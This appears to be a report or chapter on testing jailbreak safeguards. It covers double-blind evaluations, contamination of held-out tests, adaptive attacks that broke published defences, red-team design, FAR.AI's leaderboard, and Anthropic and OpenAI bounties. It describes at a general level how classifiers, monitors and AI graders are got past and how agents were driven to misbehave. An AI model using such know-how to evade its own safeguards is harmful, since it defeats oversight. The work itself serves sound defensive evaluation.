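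Another remedy is to run the model where the developer and the evaluator cannot see each other's material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model and the encrypted prompts went into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, used unreleased AILuminate prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

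The arrangement requires both sides to approve the code in advance. Because Google's code contains trade secrets, an evaluator may approve sections it cannot read if those sections can call only listed functions that cannot reach the network. However, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in the pilot, some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor restricted in this way, and that Google's own services verified the enclave. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

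Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense comes from legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a small model that fits on one graphics processor, and Google and its partners published no safety score. To test a safeguarded system this way, the parties would also have to move its classifiers and monitoring into the enclave.

A model may have trained on text close to a test item even if the test set never leaked. For example, when a writer adapts a jailbreak from a public forum, the original may already be in the model's training data. The developer can search that data for matching text, but the search misses paraphrases, and the evaluator cannot easily check that it was thorough. Writing prompts from scratch is safer but much more expensive, particularly when the topic requires a chemist or a virologist.

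Repeated scoring leaks information even if no one sees a prompt. Suppose a system's true attack success rate is 4%, and it passes if at most 3% of attacks succeed on a set of 500 held-out prompts. A single version has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten equally weak versions, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. Versions of the same system fail on many of the same prompts, so the real figure would be lower, but resubmitting still raises the developer's chance of passing.

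Companies do test many versions. Meta tried 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, according to a study of leaderboards that MINT Research quotes. The remedy is a fixed limit on test runs, including unpublished ones. This gives builders fewer measurements on fresh material, so they may discover a serious weakness later. Returning only a pass or fail leaks less information than returning a score, but a team that just missed the threshold cannot tell that it was close.

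Published examples reveal the style of a test. MLCommons offers 1,200 demonstration prompts under an open licence, and its technical page describes them as a 10% random sample of the official test. They seem more likely to have come from the practice set than the hidden set, in which case the hidden prompts are still secret, but developers have a good guide to them. If they came from the hidden set, a tenth of it is public. A buyer should ask which set was sampled. Custodians can avoid the problem by publishing only retired items, but outsiders then have less evidence for judging the quality of the current ones.

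### How much fitting occurs

The longest record of fitting to a test comes from outside AI safety, where researchers have rebuilt well-known tests and compared scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and improvements on the old test carried over to the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that years of reusing the old test had done little harm. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in the selection of the new pictures, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

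Results for language models were more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems written to match a popular public set, GSM8k. Several families of models scored consistently lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8k. The leading models of the time scored nearly as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k.

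These findings are reassuring for someone choosing between models, since a ranking can stay the same even when all the scores are too high. They are much less reassuring for someone certifying a safeguard, who needs to know the failure rate. If the share of attacks blocked falls from 99% to 91%, the drop is only 8 points, but nine times as many attacks succeed. Another limitation is that nobody chose the new pictures or sums to defeat the models.

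In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming ability, during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, so the two errors could offset each other and produce a plausible but wrong total. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

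Outsiders could examine the SWE-bench problems because they were public. A secret test may contain just as many errors, but far fewer people can spot them. Before the first run, the custodian should therefore pay an independent reviewer, bound by a confidentiality agreement, to check a sample of the hidden items and their grading.

### Anthropic's fall from 86% to 4.4%

The most widely quoted result for a jailbreak safeguard comes from an automated test of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The attack success rate was 86% without them and 4.4% with them. Both systems faced the same prompts, so the classifiers blocked many attacks that the model alone let through.

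It is less clear how new those attacks were to the classifiers. Anthropic trained them on prompts that Claude had helped to generate from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, translating some of the prompts and rewriting others in the style of known jailbreaks. The test prompts were also machine-generated, and they included many of the most effective known attacks, along with some designed to evade classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' full paper calls the test jailbreaks "held-out". That rules out training on the same prompts, but a held-out prompt can still use the same technique as hundreds of training prompts. And if the jailbreaks Anthropic used to tune the classifiers' thresholds overlapped with the 10,000 test prompts, the 4.4% figure partly measures performance on attacks the classifiers were tuned on.

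An average success rate doesn't show whether a safeguard is weaker against unfamiliar techniques. An average of 4.4% could mean that every technique succeeded 4.4% of the time. It could also mean that nine-tenths of the prompts used familiar techniques, which succeeded 1% of the time, and the rest used unfamiliar ones, which succeeded 35% of the time. Testing more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't show which case is true.

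Anthropic later found two classes of jailbreak that got past these classifiers, which suggests that their protection is uneven. Human challengers also found a universal jailbreak. A buyer offered a figure like 4.4% should ask for the rate on each technique, and which techniques were absent from both training and threshold tuning.

### Public safety scores in late 2026

Many buyers will see a published ranking long before they see a held-out result. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals.

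It helps that the ranking counts harmless requests, because a model cannot reach the top by refusing everything. However, any developer can train on the four public evaluations, and developers are most likely to have prepared for common attack techniques. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own servers, so even its own prompts reach the companies it ranks. It runs open models locally without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker could do with them, but it means the ranking compares protected products with models that lack that protection. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

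In a paper published on 13 November, less than three weeks before the launch, Anthropic criticised tests built from single prompts and refusal rates. Business Standard reports its example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as a way to help a widowed relative find a partner with money. The harm is visible only in the conversation as a whole, because each question looks harmless. Anthropic also warns that models may recognise test questions from their training data, and recommends new and varied ones. The criticism is sound, although Anthropic has an interest in how others measure safety because it sells models that rankings like this one compare.

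Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that Gemini 3 Pro and one configuration of Grok 4.1 Fast did well against single prompts but failed much more often when the attacker could continue the conversation. Attacks over several turns succeeded 88.30% of the time with Grok's reasoning mode off, compared with 43.47% with it on. Newer models have replaced both, but a current model that scores well on single prompts could have a similar gap.

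Anthropic proposes instead that one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model answers. Each run produces a different conversation, so memorised wording is less useful. This method takes more computing time than a fixed list, and the results depend on AI graders that may favour longer answers or models from their own company. Builders can also run the simulated user thousands of times and train their model against its habits. A custodian who uses this method should hold out the scenarios and the simulated user's instructions, as with written prompts.

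## Commissioning a red team that has not seen the safeguards

Unlike the fixed prompts in a held-out set, a red teamer can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, switching technique or spending an hour working out which safeguard blocked it. Real attackers do this too, so a red team gives a better idea of what the safeguards will face after release, though the result depends heavily on who the red teamers are.

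### How much adaptation matters

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after running fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs on a small budget. The new team, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead chose the method they thought most likely to break each defence.

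Three of the four attack methods were automated. Each of these proposes attacks, scores the results, then keeps and revises the most promising attacks. One uses the model's internal calculations, one trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and one breeds new attacks from earlier ones. The fourth method was an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

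| Type of defence | Defences retested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | MELON, Data Sentinel | Up to 95% for MELON; attackers bypassed Data Sentinel in every case |

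Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate against it.

The contestants did even better than the programs. On a selected group of scenarios, the breeding program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. This doesn't show that a single hired expert would beat the program, because the contestants' result combines many people's attempts.

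These rates are not a forecast for a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues did not limit their computing, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When attacking filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary user would not see. Most of the defences mainly address prompt injection, and the study tested them one at a time, whereas large developers combine several, though combining filters did not stop the attacks either. But the study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts.

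Researchers had learned this once before, with image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. The important point for a buyer is that the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences and wrongly concluded that they were sound. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each one must be carefully tuned to the defence. The 2025 results soften that conclusion, since general methods broke most of the defences tested, though people still picked the method each time.

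### Whom to recruit, and what makes them fresh

Hiring outsiders does not guarantee independence. Suppose a firm attacked last year's version of a system and the developer repaired everything the firm reported. This year's safeguards then already fit that firm's habits. If the same people find nothing, the safeguards may have become strong, or they may have become strong only against those people. A fresh red team rules out the second explanation. No standard definition exists, but a buyer can write three conditions into the contract:

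- No shared staff. Nobody on the team has worked on the developer's safeguards, or on an earlier red team whose findings the builders used. Red teamers change employers and work freelance, so the buyer should check the people as well as the firm.
- No shared attack library. Neither the team nor its suppliers have given or sold their private attacks to the developer. The team may use public techniques, but the developer has probably prepared for those.
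- No sight of earlier findings. The team does not read previous red-team reports, which would steer it towards weaknesses that the builders already know about.

A team that meets all three conditions is fresh for one round only, because the builders will repair what it reports.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of attacks on its GPT-5.6 models by four private organisations, starting on 3 June. OpenAI prefers returning testers because they already know its categories of harm and its safeguards, and they build up techniques from one launch to the next. This is a good reason to use them to find flaws, but not to treat their results as certification, especially as OpenAI was changing the safeguards in response to their findings throughout the month. A buyer who can afford both should use returning testers during development and a fresh team at the end, and should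 report the two results separately.

Designers should also try to break their own defences. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time doing this by hand, because they are often in the best position to find the weak points. But the 13 image defences show why nobody else should rely on a designer's failure to break their own defence.

### What to tell the testers

A fresh team usually knows less about the system, which can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. MELON relies on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. The breeding program beat it 76% of the time without knowing about the check, and 95% of the time once the attackers knew the full design. An uninformed team would therefore have credited MELON with blocking 24% of attacks, when it blocks only 5% against someone who has read the paper.

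Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human attackers details of every defence in the system. Security engineers generally assume that attackers know the design, because documents leak and employees leave. But most people who would misuse a chatbot don't know it, so a fully briefed team will make the safeguards look weaker than they are against ordinary outsiders. A briefing can also mislead the team if the builders write it, since they will describe only the parts they have thought about.

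The developer can describe the safeguards to the red team without breaking any of the three conditions for freshness, as long as the description leaves out past findings, such as which attacks have worked. It can also let the team practise on an older version of the system if nothing from the practice reaches the builders.

The 22 testers in the plan for version 4.2 have no inside knowledge, so their results can support a claim about outsiders working alone. That claim would no longer be reliable if the design leaked. A cautious buyer could give the testers the design documents after their 100 hours, let them test for another 20, and record any breaks from those extra hours separately.

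### How much access to give

Testers with ordinary accounts see only what a customer sees, so the hours they spend are comparable with a real attacker's. This matters if the claim is about how much effort an attack takes. The disadvantage is that testers spend many of those hours guessing why an attempt failed.

Testers work much faster if they can see the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI gave its private red teams a connection that behaved like the product but also showed, in real time, how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that reviews suspicious conversations. AISI also received the exact policy wording. Real attackers would have none of this information, as OpenAI points out, so a break that takes five hours with it might take an outsider far longer. Giving testers these signals is usually still worthwhile, because it partly makes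 up for their having only a few weeks when the public will have months to attack the product.

Access to the unmitigated model, or something close to it, also lets a red team check whether a jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak that its automated attacks had found and tested it on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced performance. With blocking on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%. Without the 83.0% figure, a reader could not tell whether the 10.0% was due to good safeguards or to a jailbreak that impaired the model.

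After further repairs aimed at this attack, it completed no tasks at all, though a new one might do better.

Giving outsiders access to an unmitigated model creates a risk, because anyone with a leaked login could use the model for everything the safeguards are meant to prevent. In most cases the developer can instead keep the model and run the testers' jailbreaks on it while the testers watch.

### How many hours or dollars to allow

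The time a red team needs varies greatly with the model and the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) described tests in which it took about five hours to unlock misuse of biology and about 10 minutes to unlock other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. A one-day exercise would have been long enough to distinguish those models, but a buyer would learn little from it about a system that takes a week to break.

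According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. A tester who works eight hours a day needs twelve and a half working days to complete 100 hours, so a five-day window cannot support the claim about version 4.2, however many people the firm sends. The developer has to allow more time or make a weaker claim.

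Hours are the natural unit for measuring human attackers' effort, and they can be used directly to calculate what a clean result proves. They are less useful for automated attacks, because a rich attacker can rent enough machines to do a year's computation in an afternoon. A budget in dollars covers both people and machines and makes models easy to compare, but the cost of an attack depends on the tools the attacker already has, which may have taken years to build.

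The buyer should also decide whether testers stop at the first break. Stopping saves money and gives a clear time to failure, but continuing shows whether the safeguards have one gap or many.

### What counts as a break, and who grades it

OpenAI asked its private testers for universal jailbreaks, which had to produce forbidden answers to several different requests. It then tried the promising ones on longer tasks, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Testing in two steps keeps the focus on the attacks that matter most and avoids arguments over single bad answers.

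A red team that counts only universal jailbreaks can miss a serious problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyber misuse led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Red teams should also log narrow jailbreaks and near misses, in a separate column, since an attack that works on 70% of requests is serious even if the threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75%.

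Developers have good reasons to grade the results themselves, because they know their own policies and can check answers against threat models too sensitive to share. But they also have a strong reason to grade leniently, because they like to advertise that a model withstood outside attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often use unpublished criteria, and that companies dispute the severity of even the findings of FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Gleave runs. Both report jailbreaks, so they are hardly neutral, but the conflict of interest they describe is clear. They welcome a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic recently published with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Outside graders could use such a scale instead of inventing their own.

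Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most large exercises use an AI grader. Attackers can fool these graders just as they fool safeguards, and automated attacks that learn from a grader's scores are especially likely to exploit its mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to have an AI system sort the answers and independent specialists read every answer it marks as a successful attack, plus a sample of the rest.

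### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues), which compares four leading models under the same attacks. The researchers began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, drawn mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500.

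The researchers tried each attack on a few harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 more from that field. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the field's full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one or more fields.

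| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds because the search never succeeded. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and chooses building blocks at random. Someone with a different method might pay much less.

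On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert did well in the same fields where random attacks did well, so the expert mostly found more ways through the same weak points. Still, a buyer who had paid only for the random search would have badly underestimated how easily a skilled person could break either model.

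Test conditions differed slightly between models. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and with a lower limit on answer length. It also ran the first round on Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting, which probably made them slightly easier to break. These differences could not plausibly explain a gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

The grading raises more doubt about some of the zeros. FAR.AI used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score the answers, and its staff checked the scoring by labelling 600 answers by hand. The automated system wrongly reported a success in only 2.3% of the failed attacks, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none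 on Grok 4.5. The improvement may be real, because those ten passed the threshold despite the grader's errors, which means the miss rate must vary between attacks. But somebody should reread the near misses before relying on it. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not change the ranking of the models, and they are surely right about the overall counts.

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably draw out practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop such attacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result a floor and "not a certificate of safety", and suggests that governments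 could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be sensible, provided that officials use it to reject bad candidates and then test the rest properly.

The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise, saying that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". The test could not show this, because an attack that worked on half the requests in a field would not have counted as universal.

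FAR.AI may also not have been a fresh red team for all four models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers. A developer that had used FAR.AI's earlier findings to build its current safeguards would have had an advantage over one that had not. Anyone relying on the ranking should ask which companies FAR.AI had worked with.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

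FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had disclosed in its 9 July system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing. AISI often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch. AISI expects further red teaming to find similar ones.

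This account comes from OpenAI, whose product failed, and AISI lists no post about these tests among its publications up to late October 2026. The basic finding is credible because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, but the card does not give the number of testers, rounds or jailbreaks.

The most important difference between the exercises is probably that only AISI's testers adapted their attacks. In FAR.AI's exercise, Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers. They explain that these methods take a lot of resources but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The exercise was therefore closer to a very large fixed test than to a full red team. The expert chose good combinations in advance but did not adjust them for any particular model.

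AISI also had far more access. Its testers could see how the classifiers responded and read the monitor's reasoning, while FAR.AI used the interface available to any paying developer. AISI's tests included long tasks in which the model uses software tools, while FAR.AI tested only chat. AISI attacked pre-launch versions, and OpenAI had blocked the reported jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI began.

The two exercises differ in all of these ways at once, and any one of the differences could have changed the result. Separating their effects would require changing one condition at a time, for example by giving AISI's testers ordinary accounts. That experiment would also show how long skilled people need to break the product without special help, which is the figure that matters most to a buyer.

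Results for GPT-5.5 were split in the same way. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With two such cases, last-minute repairs alone seem unlikely to explain FAR.AI's clean result on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither July result automatically applies to the GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use now. OpenAI released a new version under the same name in August, with its own safety document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

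### Signs of a weak exercise

Companies' accounts of red teaming most often leave out how much effort went into it. "External experts tested the model extensively" could describe three people for an afternoon or fifty people for a month. OpenAI gives the number of private organisations and the length of their access, which is more than many companies do, but not how many people took part or how many hours they worked. It is more precise about automated attacks, which used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 processor, or about 80 years. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's safeguards did not stop, so a large amount of one kind of testing does not make up for too little of another.

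Many reports describe the testers only as "experts". A chemist can judge whether an answer is dangerous but may not know how to get past a classifier, while a skilled jailbreaker may mistake confident nonsense for a working recipe. The report should state what the testers had broken before and who checked the technical content. FAR.AI's exercise is open to criticism on both counts, although its researchers disclose the facts. One person built all 500 expert attacks, so they reflect that person's habits, and the staff who labelled the answers did not specialise in the weapons concerned.

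A test's narrow scope is easy to overlook when the headline is about the whole model. If testers tried only English, only chat or only chemistry, the result applies only to that. Readers should compare the scope with how customers use the product. For example, a company that sells an AI agent to write and run software learns little from a test in which the model could not use tools.

Reports that list only successes or only failures are hard to interpret. If a firm announces five jailbreaks without saying how many attempts it made, a buyer cannot tell whether the system was weak or the team was persistent. The same problem arises when a report omits a whole subject. OpenAI's passage on AISI's tests mentions jailbreaks only in the cyber domain, so readers cannot tell whether AISI also attacked the biological safeguards and failed, or never tried. Companies more often leave out the successes,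 reporting that testers found no universal jailbreak without mentioning the narrow ones. A buyer can prevent this by requiring the firm to publish every line of attack it tried, the hours spent on each and the best result, while keeping the attacks themselves confidential.

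## Running jailbreak challenges and bug bounties

A public jailbreak challenge or bug bounty offers a prize and lets participants decide how long to try for it. It can attract hundreds of people, with a wider range of methods than a single firm could supply. But the organiser can't control who attacks or how hard they work, so the result is difficult to interpret if nobody finds a jailbreak. Anthropic's unusually detailed accounts of its own challenges show how much the outcome depends on the rules.

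### Anthropic's invited round

In 2024 Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

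Participants had to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much harmful detail as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered. It told participants how the safeguards were arranged, and for most of the programme it let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

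Participants submitted 113 reports over two months, and none answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

The figure usually quoted for this round, "over 3,000 hours", is the low end of an estimate. The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs, adjusted them using participants' own reports, and got a mean of 4,720, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours. Even the mean is only 26 hours per active participant, so the round provides little evidence about attackers who would spend 100 hours each.

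The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it unusable as a product. One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues set the report aside because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but someone certifying the whole system should count it as a failure, because a real attacker would have received the same text.

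The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. For example, some participants obtained very long answers that earned points through volume. The scores probably overstate how useful these answers would be to an attacker. But participants who worked on beating the grader had less time to work on beating the safeguards, so the results could make the safeguards look either weaker or stronger than they were. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest.

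### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic then let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Almost everything about the test changed.

| | Invited round, 2024 | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (over 3,000 at the low end) | 3,700 hours, in over 300,000 chats |
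| Safeguards | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later version, apparently the one that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
| Task | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report, by number of questions answered | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
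| Feedback | Usually one resubmission | Immediate automated grading |
| Universal jailbreaks | None, apart from the software error | One |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because its finder had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the attack for some other questions. The other two finishers used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 it chose to give the two who had missed the advertised prizes.

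If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it would have reported no successes. It announced the prizes only on the third day, so the first successes came after barely three days of paid competition.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the weaknesses participants found. Even so, the failure is more informative than the earlier clean result, because the demo's safeguards were much closer to a product a company could sell.

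Anthropic reports 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and didn't pass any questions. The 339 spent an average of about 11 hours each.

Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes, but because just four people finished, one wrong grade could matter. It therefore regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short.

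### The next generation of classifiers

Anthropic used further bounties, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, to compare four versions of its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Reported time to find |
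|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused 0.05% of real traffic, which made it practical to deploy, unlike the 2024 prototype. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. Anthropic says it has the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested. The measured rates support this, but if the system were no stronger than the two-stage one, participants would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time.

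The count of zero for the two-stage system may also reflect a stricter standard for a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues say that no attack on that system produced answers with detail "similar to" an unguarded model's, but they use the half-detail threshold for the final system. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system.

The rules also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with grading guides and replaced four of the eight target questions, which probably made good attacks easier to develop. But it also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so people had less reason to report a partial success. It isn't known which effect was larger, so comparing the four rates gives only a rough measure of progress.

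Participants who return for several rounds are not a fresh red team. In a separate experiment, Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose material had never gone into training. This implies that other red teamers' material had. A buyer should ask for separate results from newcomers.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run its biology challenges by application and invitation. The first, in July 2025, covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes in September but also required that the prompt not set off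 OpenAI's moderation.

OpenAI narrowed the task in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for programmers. The top prize was still $25,000, but OpenAI dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a standing private programme that would move on to each new model, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

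None of the four announcements reports how many people took part in an earlier round, how long they spent, or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had claimed the old one, or because somebody had and it wanted to hear about the next jailbreak quickly. From the announcements alone, an outsider can tell that OpenAI looks for universal jailbreaks, but not how hard they are to find.

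Even a published clean result would be narrow. The main prize covers one prompt in a new chat, so it leaves out attackers who adapt their wording to each question or build up to a question over a long conversation. A result from Codex Desktop also might not apply to ChatGPT, which may have different safeguards.

Halving the number of questions also makes it easier for a jailbreak to count as universal. In the earlier illustration, an attacker with a 60% chance at each step got through ten steps about 0.6% of the time, but would get through five about 8% of the time. A win in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of a universal jailbreak than a win in 2025. If nobody won, that would be somewhat stronger evidence of safety than the same result in 2025.

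### Public contests on AI agents

Developers have been more willing to publish results on prompt injection against AI agents. Gray Swan, a company with an online arena for red teamers, ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by AISI and by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to misbehave in all the ways the contest targeted.

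Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper gives an average of 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. Both figures are legitimate, so comparing two contests requires checking what each one counts.

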